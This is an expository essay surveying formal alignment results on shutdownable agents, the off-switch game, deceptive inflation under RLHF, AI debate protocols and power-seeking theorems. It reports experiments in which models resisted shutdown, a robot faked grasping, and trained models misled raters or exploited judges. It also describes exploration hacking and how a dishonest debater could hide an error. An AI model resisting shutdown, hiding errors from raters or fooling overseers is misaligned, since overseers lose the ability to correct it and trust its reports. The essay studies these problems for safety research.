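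*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have preferences only between lives (or "trajectories") of the same length. Such an agent never prefers a long life to a short one, however much better the long one becomes. Given some further conditions, the agent won't give up anything to change how long it is likely to run.

Thornley's example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip and will probably stop there. If it resists, it loses that paperclip but will probably survive to make two more.

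| | Short life | Long life | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (probability 0.9) | 3 paperclips (0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (0.1) | 2 paperclips (0.9) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximizer resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. Thornley's agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing shutdown is better by one paperclip whether its life is short or long, so the agent allows it. This works even though making paperclips is the wrong goal. The proof covers only cases in which the agent has to give something up to resist.

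Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tried to train this behavior into reinforcement learning agents and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, using a reward that falls when an agent repeatedly picks lives of the same length. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the reinforcement learning agents scored close to the maximum in small grid worlds, both for varying the length of their lives and for collecting coins within each length.

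Thorstad argues that such agents will be much less useful than those scores suggest. In one grid world, an episode lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and has time to collect both coins. An agent trained by Cullen and colleagues presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the extra steps gave access to a thousand coins. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that they'll be richer if they don't pay their taxes, whether or not they end up in jail. Thornley had already answered a similar comparison, in which a car owner can pay somebody to make a smashed windshield less likely. The owner would rather pay and have an intact windshield than not pay and have a smashed one, whereas the agent has no matching preference for a longer episode. The agent therefore isn't making a mistake by its own standards. But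 the user may well want the thousand coins, and Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary meaning of the word.

Thorstad also objects that the first theorem leaves out the moment when somebody asks the agent to shut down. A dog that picks up something disgusting would rather eat it, but may drop it when told to. An agent might likewise prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once people have asked, either because the request suggests that something is wrong or because it cares about what they want. One of Thornley's six conditions requires the agent to be indifferent to whether it has tried to manipulate the button, and Thorstad thinks an agent with any respect for human wishes would violate this condition after a request. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike manipulating the button, but doubts that anyone could be confident the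 training had worked in every situation.

Experiments give each of them some support. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through math problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the researchers also told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining to three leading models how to comply removed the resistance. So asking a model to allow shutdown can make a large difference, as Thorstad expects, but designers can't rely on this. None of these tests involved a task in which the model could do serious harm.

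The model left out the request, much as the Wi-Fi proof left out key installation. Both theorems are true, and in each case a reader found the omission.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, offers a construction meant to satisfy all five of the 2015 requirements. It begins with a proof that no agent maximizing a single ordinary reward can do so in every environment, if the environment includes a way to rewrite the reward and some disasters that the reward wrongly counts as good. Nayebi therefore uses five separate utilities, listed here from most to least important:

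1. Wait for a human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Tell the truth.
4. Avoid actions that permanently remove options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds these up with weights $\alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5$, spaced so that success at the task can't make up for breaking a safety rule. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues that an instruction to shut down should take absolute priority over any task.

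Nayebi proves that in a single round the best policy is always to wait for approval. The first utility already favors this policy, since it is +1 for waiting and −1 for either acting or switching off, and the proof confirms that the other four utilities can't outweigh it. The proof doesn't cover how to train a system to have these utilities. An agent that follows the policy also has to ask permission for everything it does.

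A second theorem extends the guarantee to many rounds and to agents with imperfectly learned utilities, but its assumptions are very restrictive. Let $\gamma$ be the discount factor, which measures how much the agent values a reward one round from now compared with the same reward today. The theorem has three safety margins, each of which must be larger than $2B_{\max}\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible contribution from the task. One of the margins is always smaller than $\alpha_4$. But $B_{\max}$ is always larger than $4\alpha_4$, because the first three weights are each larger than the fourth. The assumptions can therefore hold only if

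$$\alpha_4 > \frac{8\alpha_4\gamma}{1-\gamma}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \gamma < \frac{1}{9}.$$

An agent with such a low discount factor would care very little about anything beyond the current round. Reinforcement learning for long tasks normally uses values close to 1. The limit of 1/9 holds for any choice of weights, so it wouldn't help to widen the gaps between them as $\gamma$ approaches 1, as Nayebi suggests future versions could do.

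Another problem is that the abstract states a guarantee if each utility is learned to a small mean-squared error, while the theorem limits the largest error over every possible history. This is a much stronger requirement, because a learned utility can be accurate on average and badly wrong in the few situations that an optimizing agent seeks out. Over-optimized reward models in human feedback training fail in this way.

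The promise of net benefit to humans is weaker still. It needs $g \ge B$, where $B$ is the most the task can be worth in one round and $g$ is defined as the lowest expected worth in any round. Taken literally, this condition requires the task to go perfectly in every round, and even then the formula allows no error. The paper also describes $g$ as a total over time, which would make the condition more sensible but doesn't match the definition.

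Nayebi's summary, *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility Guarantees*, lists the paper for AAAI 2026, a major AI conference, so reviewers had presumably accepted it. A machine-checked version of the theorem might have passed too, because a theorem can be valid even when its assumptions are hard to meet. Trying to give one realistic example that meets the assumptions exposes the limit on $\gamma$, and this takes only a few lines of algebra.

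Soares and colleagues had also raised a more basic objection to this kind of design ten years earlier. They argued that penalizing an agent for deception or for blocking the button gives it a reason to look for harmful actions that the penalties don't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. Nayebi's proof doesn't answer this objection, because it assumes that the safety utilities cover everything they should.

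### The off-switch game

A different approach is to make the robot unsure what people want, so that it has something to learn from a person who reaches for the switch. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to the human, who knows the value of $U$ when the robot doesn't. The robot wants whatever is best for the human and has three options:

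- It can act without asking, which is worth $E[U]$ on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can defer, which means proposing the action and letting the human either allow it or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when $U$ is positive and stops it when $U$ is negative, so deferring is worth $\max(U, 0)$. This is never less than $U$ and never less than 0. The same must be true of the averages, so

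$$E[\max(U, 0)] \ge \max(E[U], 0).$$

The robot can't do better than to defer. Suppose $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth $6 - 4 = 2$. Deferring is worth 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. If the robot already knew the value of $U$, it would gain nothing by deferring.

People also make mistakes. Suppose the human gives the wrong answer with probability $p$. Then deferring is worth

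$$0.6 \times 10(1-p) - 0.4 \times 10p = 6 - 10p,$$

which is more than 2 only if $p$ is below 0.4. With the same payoffs, if the robot thinks the action is good with probability $q$, deferring beats acting only when $p < 1 - q$. In other words, the human has to be wrong less often than the robot expects to be. A robot that is 95% sure of itself will ignore anyone who errs more than 5% of the time.

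*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) studies irrational humans in more detail. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion in a version where the robot estimates the human's preferences from a signal. It finds that if the human isn't fully rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if the robot is uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already named a somewhat rational human and an uncertain robot as their two key assumptions, so this flaw was hardly hidden.

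The robot must also consider that its plan could be harmful. Suppose its programmers told it to maximize people's inner satisfaction, and it is deciding which drugs to give them. It thinks the best plan might be worth +10 or only +4, but it has never considered that drugging people could be bad. In every case it can imagine, $\max(U, 0)$ is just $U$, so asking for permission has no benefit. If the human makes even occasional mistakes, asking is worse than acting without permission. When somebody tries to switch the robot off, it can only conclude that they are making one of those mistakes.

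Carey's 2017 paper showed formally that programming errors of this kind can remove the robot's incentive to obey a shutdown command. But the drug example comes from Soares and colleagues, who used it in prose in 2015, before the off-switch game appeared, to argue that uncertainty about goals wouldn't be enough. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) later made the argument informally too, using an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips and is unsure only about which color people would like. Informal review therefore identified this problem first, and the formal work made it clearer which assumption fails.

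*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds that an AI might not value learning in the way the model requires, and that even if it does, it might not be certain to learn what people really prefer. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the robot in the game is already trying to do what is best for the human, and that getting a robot to do this is an unsolved problem.

### When the robot knows something the human doesn't

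The original game gives the human all the relevant information. Garber and colleagues found that when the human and the robot each see only part of the situation, the robot may avoid being switched off even if the human is perfectly rational.

Suppose a robot is about to install some software. The robot can see whether it has version A or version B, and the human knows whether the computer is old or new. Neither can tell the other, and all four combinations are equally likely. The installation is worth:

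| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Version A | +10 | −10 |
| Version B | −2 | +12 |

If the robot always asks, the human has to decide without knowing the version. The installation is worth an average of 4 on an old computer and 1 on a new one, so the human always allows it, and the overall average is 2.5. They do better if the robot asks only when it has version A. The human then knows from being asked that it has version A, and allows the installation only on an old computer, for an average of 5. When the robot has version B, it installs it without asking, which is also worth 5 on average. This is their best plan, even though the robot sometimes installs version B on an old computer, which the human would have stopped if they had known the version.

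The obvious solution is to let the robot report the version, but the model also led to a result that is hard to guess. According to Nayebi, Garber and colleagues showed that giving the human more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. This can happen because the robot's decision to wait is a signal, and new information changes what the signal means. Nobody seems to have pointed this out before someone wrote down the game, and in informal discussion most people would probably assume that a better informed overseer is always safer. The result is therefore one of the better examples of people finding something by writing a formal model that they had missed in discussion. It is less clear how often it would matter in practice.

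Nayebi's agent avoids this problem because it gets a reward for waiting, whatever the human knows. It would also wait in the software example, so it would get only 2.5 unless it could tell the human which version it had.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Similar problems arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) models raters who can't see everything the system did and fill in the rest from their own beliefs.

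Let $J$ be the true average value of the system's behavior and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the average value that raters think it has. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which they overestimate it and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-.$$

Ordinary training maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$. Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both measured against some reference behavior:

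- *Deceptive inflation*: raters overestimate the system more than before ($E^+$ rises), and its ratings improve ($J_{\text{obs}}$ rises).
- *Overjustification*: raters underestimate the system less than before ($E^-$ falls), but its work gets worse ($J$ falls).

As an illustration, suppose an AI agent installs software and succeeds 60% of the time. A success is worth 10, and a failure that the user knows about is worth 0. The rater sees only a log. If the log shows an error, the rater correctly values the work at 0. If it shows no error, the rater values the work at 8, since clean logs are sometimes misleading. The agent could behave in three ways:

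| Behavior | True value $J$ | $E^+$ | $E^-$ | Rating $J_{\text{obs}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Install the software and report any errors | 6 | 0 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| Hide all error messages | 4 | 5.2 | 1.2 | 8 |
| Print a long proof of what happened | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Hiding errors, a form of deceptive inflation, makes each failure worth −5 because the user relies on software that doesn't work. But every log now looks clean, so the rating rises to 8. The long proof is an example of overjustification. It lets the rater value the work exactly, but it wastes 1 unit of the user's time on every job. Training would produce an agent that hides errors. If the developers prevented that, training would produce one that writes the long proof, and the honest, concise agent would still come last.

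Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these failures must occur whenever training finds a top-rated behavior and the behavior that is really best is rated lower. The trained behavior then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ and a lower $J$ than the best one, so its $E^+ - E^-$ must be higher, which means that either $E^+$ is higher or $E^-$ is lower.

People had noticed deceptive inflation well before this result. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects from human feedback, but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Overjustification is the less familiar half, and it is easier to overlook in prose because an agent that shows its work looks well-behaved.

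Wen and colleagues later tested language models on reading and programming questions in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). After training on human feedback, the models were better at convincing people with limited time that their answers were right, but no better at answering correctly. This fits the theorem's account of deceptive inflation, although the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two failures. The theorem doesn't determine how large either failure will be, because that depends on what raters assume about what they can't see. In the software example, a rater who valued a clean log at 4 instead of 8 would rate hidden errors at 4, and training would then favor the long proof.

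## Formal models of debate between AI systems

Debate is one way to help raters who can't see everything, because it rewards a second AI system for pointing out what the first one hides. Researchers have been proving theorems about it since 2018, longer than for any other oversight scheme. They have also found several problems with it, using different methods.

### The 2018 theorem

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. They proved that if both debaters play perfectly, such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is working out who wins from a given Go position, if the rules limit the number of moves.

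One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose the first debater lies and claims that there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. It must also say how many there are in each half of the range, and if these numbers add up to 26, at least one is wrong. The second debater picks a half with a wrong number, and they repeat the process:

| Range in dispute | True number of primes | Number the liar claims |
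|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 |
| 91 | 0 | 1 |

The judge only has to check the sums and notice that 91 is 7 × 13.

For primes up to a 200-digit number, the same debate takes fewer than 700 rounds. But the second debater has to know the true number of primes to pick the right half each time. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about $10^{100}$ steps. The theorem avoids this difficulty by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

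Irving and colleagues stated this assumption and called their complexity results "analogies only". They also warned that a much stronger debater may tell lies that its opponent can't refute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says it is still tempting to take the theorem to mean that people could supervise AI systems that solve PSPACE problems, and argues that research on oversight should focus on learning.

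### Obfuscated arguments

In 2020 Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, reported what happened when people debated physics questions in front of human judges. Dishonest debaters found several loopholes, and the researchers closed most of them by changing the rules. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. The researchers' solution was to let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. (With human debaters, a teammate had to play the copy.)

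They had no solution for obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the mistake. They give a recipe for building one in formal logic. Suppose the liar has to defend a false claim $F$. It picks a statement $A$ that is about 50% likely to be true as far as either debater knows, and claims that:

1. $A$ is true.
2. If $A$ is true, then $F$ is true.

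In a debate, a liar can split a false claim into two statements, exactly one of which is false, though nobody knows which. The liar can then split each statement in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 small claims, only one of which is false. The honest debater can say only that each claim has about a 0.1% chance of being wrong. A liar could say the same about a long argument that is completely correct, so the judge can't tell the two situations apart.

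Barnes and Christiano believed that a dishonest debater could do this for every physics question they had been studying. The 2018 theorem is still true, because a debater with unlimited computing power would check all 1,024 claims. For debaters with limited power, they concluded that judges can trust only arguments that are short enough to check in full, or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. As far as anyone knows, this excludes most of PSPACE.

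Barnes and Christiano credit Irving and others with raising the general problem several years earlier, by noting that perfect play might take too much computation. The experiments showed that people could create this problem on purpose and make the result look like honest debate. So informal reasoning found the flaw, and experiments showed how serious it was. A proof checker would have accepted the 2018 proof, because the unlimited debaters were a stated assumption. A formal specification might have helped if it had limited the debaters' computing power, but somebody would have had to think of including that limit.

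### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* requires that the honest debater be able to win with not much more work than solving the problem takes, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. To make this possible, the first debater writes out its whole argument step by step. The second debater can object to any step, and the judge checks only that step. A dishonest debater can't hide a mistake by splitting claims into harder ones, because every step is already simple enough for a person to check.

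The main theorem allows for disagreement among people. Suppose the debaters are reviewing studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and the first debater leaves one out because its methods are flawed. That debater must predict what fraction of people would agree that the study is flawed, say 75%. If the second debater objects, the judge asks human raters, and the first debater wins if the fraction who agree is close enough to 75%.

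Small errors in these predictions could add up, so the theorem uses a number $K$ to measure how sensitive the argument is. If the probability of each human answer changes by at most some small amount, the probability of the conclusion changes by at most $K$ times that amount. For an argument with $T$ steps, in which each question to a person has length $l$, the costs grow in proportion to:

| Cost | Growth |
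|---|---|
| Honest debater's work | $K^2 T \log T$ |
| Judge's work | $K^2 + l \log T$ |
| Human answers needed | $K^2$ |

The honest debater then wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes this more reliable.

If $K$ stays the same as arguments get longer, so does the number of human answers. But $K$ can be large when an argument has 1,000 steps that must all be right. If each step goes from certain to 99.9% likely, the probability of the conclusion drops to about 37%, so $K$ is at least 632 and $K^2$ is at least 399,000. Asking people about all 1,000 steps would take fewer answers. The theorem saves human effort only when $K$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{T}$.

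The constants are also very large. Even when $K = 1$, the published protocol needs about 20 million human answers to settle one disputed step, because it has to detect a difference of a sixth of a percentage point. These constants were presumably chosen to make the proof simple, so they are weak evidence of what a practical version would need.

A more basic limitation is that the first debater must write out an argument that people could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI's own reasoning is short. The theorem therefore avoids obfuscated arguments by leaving out many of the questions for which debate would be most useful.

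### The Lean proof

Irving also wrote a machine-checked proof of this theorem in Lean. It shows that the honest debater wins often enough on either side, and it counts the questions each participant asks about human judgment. According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the proof doesn't cover memory use or computing time apart from those questions. The proof also uses a slightly different definition of $K$, which makes the theorem a little stronger.

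The Lean version doesn't check the step in which the debaters generate random numbers together. In the paper, this step is meant to stop either debater from controlling the result, but the Lean version takes its random numbers from a trusted source. The Lean version also covers only the case in which the debaters already have instructions to follow. A separate theorem, proved only on paper, covers an AI that proposes its own solution and then defends it.

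Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called it "a fairly simple theorem" and a fun exercise that was useful for learning a new version of Lean. When another Lean user asked about the statement of the theorem, Irving admitted that it was "pretty lazy". (The user was puzzled by two probabilities of 3/5, which turned out to be the chances of success on each side.)

Irving reports no errors in the paper. The closest thing to a correction is the paper's remark that the Lean proof has different constants, which readers should trust if they are unsure. This is weak evidence about how often formalization finds flaws, since Irving had helped write the original proof and picked a simple theorem mainly for practice.

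### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) returns to splitting claims into smaller ones, but changes who has to find the mistake. One debater, the prover, splits the claim. The other, the estimator, says how likely each smaller claim is to be true. The prover then picks an estimate to challenge and must say whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches one that a person can judge.

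In the example with 1,024 claims, the estimator can give each one a 99.9% probability of being true. A dishonest prover that doesn't know where the mistake is can't find a badly wrong estimate, so it earns very little reward. An honest estimator also no longer has to find the mistake.

But a dishonest estimator could say the same about 1,024 claims that are all true. Its estimates would imply that the conclusion has only about a 36% chance of being true, yet each estimate would be off by a tenth of a percentage point, so an honest prover could not point to a substantial error in any of them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. In their 2025 definition, if every estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must be off by less than $\rho\varepsilon$, and the main theorem sets $\rho$ to 1/2. A long chain of steps fails this test, but a majority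 vote among many independent pieces of evidence can pass it.

They say that stability matters for usefulness but not for safety, because the estimator should still be able to beat a liar whose argument is unstable. But if developers use voting to make arguments stable, safety depends on the evidence being independent, which the protocol cannot check.

In the comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes objected that the protocol doesn't solve the original examples of obfuscated arguments. It excludes any honest argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. Barnes admired the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about the problem, and Irving agreed. Jacob Pfau, who also works on debate, thought the result might change minds, because it left obfuscated arguments as a problem only for the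 protocol's usefulness. Barnes replied that the problem had always been how to tell certain honest arguments from dishonest ones, since a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The 2025 theorem meets the requirement that the estimator's work be comparable to the prover's, but only in a technical sense. Its bound on the estimator's work includes a factor of $2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of claims in each split. If checking the full argument takes about $n^2$ steps for a question of length $n$, then $q$ is at least around 500, ignoring a constant, and the factor is about $10^{300}$. The theorem still holds because this factor doesn't grow with $n$, but no computer could carry out that many steps.

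### A false theorem and its repair

The acknowledgments in the 2025 paper thank Lean for rejecting Irving's "incomplete understandings of earlier versions of the proof". Even so, the main theorem was wrong. According to a footnote in the corrected version from July 2026, the problem was the definition of stability.

At least one difficulty with the 2025 rules comes from claims that depend on each other. Suppose a liar splits a false claim into two smaller ones, exactly one of which is false, and nobody can tell which. The estimator should give the first a 50% chance. The rules then draw a random answer for the first claim and ask how likely the second is, given that answer. The estimator has two reasonable options if the draw is "true":

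- It can say 0%, because the claims can't both be true. But the draw reveals nothing about the real answer, so the second claim is still true half the time. The prover can challenge the 0% and earn a large reward.
- It can say 50% again. The two estimates then imply that the false conclusion has a 25% chance of being true, and the liar profits from that.

Judging each claim by its overall probability, without using the draw, would remove this trap. But then a dishonest estimator could correlate its errors, for example by claiming a 4% chance that all the evidence is wrong at once. Voting cancels out independent errors but not correlated ones, so the definition of stability has to allow for them.

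This case is the strongest evidence for machine-checked proof in the history of debate. Lean should reject any complete proof of a false theorem, so anyone trying to formalize the whole result would probably have noticed the problem. Testing parts of the argument in Lean wasn't enough. Still, the correction came within about 13 months, and nothing suggests that a proof assistant found the error.

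### A limit on every debate protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler protocol for the same kind of problem. The first debater splits a claim into smaller ones and says which are true. The second debater can either win by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small mistakes or pick one of the smaller claims to continue with.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. The first debater says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of those 66 are lies. The second debater can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a lie. If the first debater had said that only 50 papers support the claim, there might be just one lie among them, and the second debater could win by pointing out how fragile the argument is.

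Li and colleagues measure this with fractional block sensitivity, a number $\rho$ from the theory of algorithms. (This $\rho$ differs from the one in the 2025 definition of stability.) In the example, $\rho$ is about 4, and the chance of finding a lie is at least $1/\rho$. If the debaters split claims $d$ times, it takes roughly $\rho^d$ debates to catch a liar. With four rounds of splitting, that is about 256 debates, while checking everything would mean looking at about 96 million claims.

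The new protocol also has a stronger guarantee. Honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 theorem showed only that for any particular liar, some estimator could do well on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For a chain of steps that must all be right, $\rho$ equals the number of steps, so there is no shortcut. Barnes and Christiano reached much the same conclusion informally in 2020, when they said that long arguments must be robust to be trusted. The theorem shows that changing the rules of debate won't remove this limit, which informal discussion couldn't have established. To get past it, researchers need to assume something more about human judgment.

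### What a safety case needs besides the theorem

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what such an argument would look like for an AI system trained by debate. They conclude that it isn't strong with current techniques. A summary, *an alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, lists the main ingredients:

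| What must hold | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Training explores enough strategies | The system never tries the best honest answers, so training can't reward them |
| The protocol deals with obfuscated arguments | A liar wins with a mistake that nobody can find |
| Human input is good enough | Training rewards answers that exploit people's mistakes |
| Training continues during use | The system behaves worse in new situations, and nobody corrects it |
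| The setting is low-stakes | A single bad action does serious harm before training can correct it |

The debate theorems are mainly about the second row. They describe the best strategies in a game, but not whether training will find them. A system might withhold its best answers so that training can't reinforce them, which researchers call exploration hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists preventing exploration hacking and dealing with systematic errors in human judgment as open problems for debate theory.

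Recent experiments have tested the judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before a debate, to separate its effect from what they already knew. The difference between human and AI judges matters because Irving and colleagues had suggested in 2018 that AI models could judge most debates, since human time is expensive. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found that debate improved on simpler methods when a weak AI judge was above a certain level of ability. So the assumption about the judge may be reasonable only for some models, and developers can test it.

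Debate may fail when debaters try harder to win. *Debate with self play best of n optimization* imitated the effect of training by having AI debaters produce several attempts and keeping the best one. This made the answers more accurate, but in some cases the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. Longer debates were more resistant to this exploitation.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes alignment safety cases more generally because they tend to justify a system after developers have built it. Industries with more experience use safety cases to find and reduce hazards throughout a system's life. On that view, the list of ingredients would be most useful before training, while developers can still change the design.

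Formal models of debate leave out some risks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can follow the rules, tell the truth and still reveal information that they shouldn't. The theorems are about whether the judge reaches the right answer, so a protocol could satisfy all of them and still allow such leaks.

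## What formal results about alignment leave out

The debate theorems concern particular procedures, but other well-known theorems concern AI systems in general, such as what most of them would do or what nobody can guarantee about them. People cite these general theorems in arguments about policy and research priorities, where few readers check the assumptions.

### The power-seeking theorems

The argument that almost any goal gives an AI system a reason to avoid shutdown was first made in prose. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proved a version of it.

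Suppose an agent can either shut down or enter a room with two places, A and B, where it can stay forever. It cares only about its average reward over an endless future, so all that matters is where it ends up. The three possible endings are worth 1, 2 and 3, in some order:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Shut down |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | Shut down |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | Enter the room |
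| 2 | 1 | 3 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | Enter the room |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | Enter the room |

Entering the room is best in four of the six cases, because the room has more places to put the highest reward.

The main theorem generalizes this. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of long-run outcomes, and suppose that swapping some pairs of states turns $D'$ into part of $D$. Take any reward function $R$ and consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. Then

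$$\#\{\text{rearrangements that favor } D\} \;\ge\; \#\{\text{rearrangements that favor } D'\}.$$

(The theorem also requires that any other outcomes that could be optimal share no states with these two sets.) In Pac-Man, for example, dying right away leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. Most rearrangements of the rewards therefore favor staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

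Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as how well the agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals. If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, and a state from which the agent can choose the better of two places has a power of 2/3. Gaining power isn't always optimal, though. Their paper includes a small environment in which one action leads to more power than another (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal with probability only 1/3, because it is a detour for most goals.

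The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent can see completely, and an agent that always acts optimally. It also counts every rearrangement of the rewards equally, although developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues discuss these limits and say that their results "do not mathematically *prove* that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power", and that they don't yet understand when power-seeking would disempower anyone else. But in the same discussion they say that optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them, and conjecture that such agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. A reader could easily mistake the conjecture for part of the theorem.

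Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, lists the paper among academic defenses of the view that AI threatens humanity's existence, and argues that the paper's theorems can't support that view. One reason is that resisting shutdown falls far short of permanently disempowering humanity. An agent with more power in the paper's sense is only better able to achieve its goals, and its goal might be, for example, to save the whales.

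Thorstad also shows that the argument depends heavily on how the states are divided up. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland has 98 states and the room still has two, the highest reward falls in Dreamland in 98% of rearrangements. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. Thorstad expects defenders to reply that a sophisticated agent would see all these states as much the same. That seems right, but then the number of states isn't a good guide to what an agent will choose.

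The last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would favor something else. Thorstad would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her. Most rearrangements of Thorstad's values favor crime because there are many possible crimes, but this doesn't make Thorstad likely to commit one. The comparison assumes that training gives AI systems reasonably good values, which is the point in dispute. But it does show that the theorem needs to be combined with evidence about the goals that training tends to produce.

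Turner has come to doubt the theorem's other main assumption, that the agent is optimal. Rewards during training shape how a system behaves, but the trained system need not have reward as its goal, and in a complex environment it will be far from optimal. When another researcher made this criticism in an online discussion, Turner defended optimal agents as a useful simplification, but later said that the critic had been right and that ignoring the point had been a serious error. Turner has since added disclaimers to the paper and regrets spending thousands of hours on proofs of this kind. As with the 2018 debate theorem, informal discussion found the weakness, which was in a stated assumption.

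The theorems still have some merit. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) drops the requirement that agents be optimal and assumes only that changing an agent's goal can redirect it toward different outcomes, which is true of many imperfect ways of making decisions. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies this to trained systems, but only "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on", so it does not answer Turner's later doubt. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes from a separate formal analysis that the idea that agents tend to seek power contains some truth but may not predict much unless one knows the agent's goals. Tarsney thinks it is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

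For current systems, the shutdown experiments described earlier are more informative than any count of reward functions.

### Whether AIXI is optimal

An older formal claim also depended on the weight given to each possibility. AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, which considers every environment that a computer could simulate, gives more weight to simpler ones, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it, but researchers have treated it as a standard for perfect intelligence, partly because of proofs that it is optimal in various senses.

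An environment counts as simple if a short program can produce it, and a program's length depends on the programming language. When the task is only to predict a sequence, enough data makes up for an unlucky choice of language. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Jan Leike and Hutter showed that this isn't true for AIXI. They proved that for any policy a computer can carry out, some language makes AIXI follow that policy as long as the policy's expected reward stays above a chosen minimum, however small.

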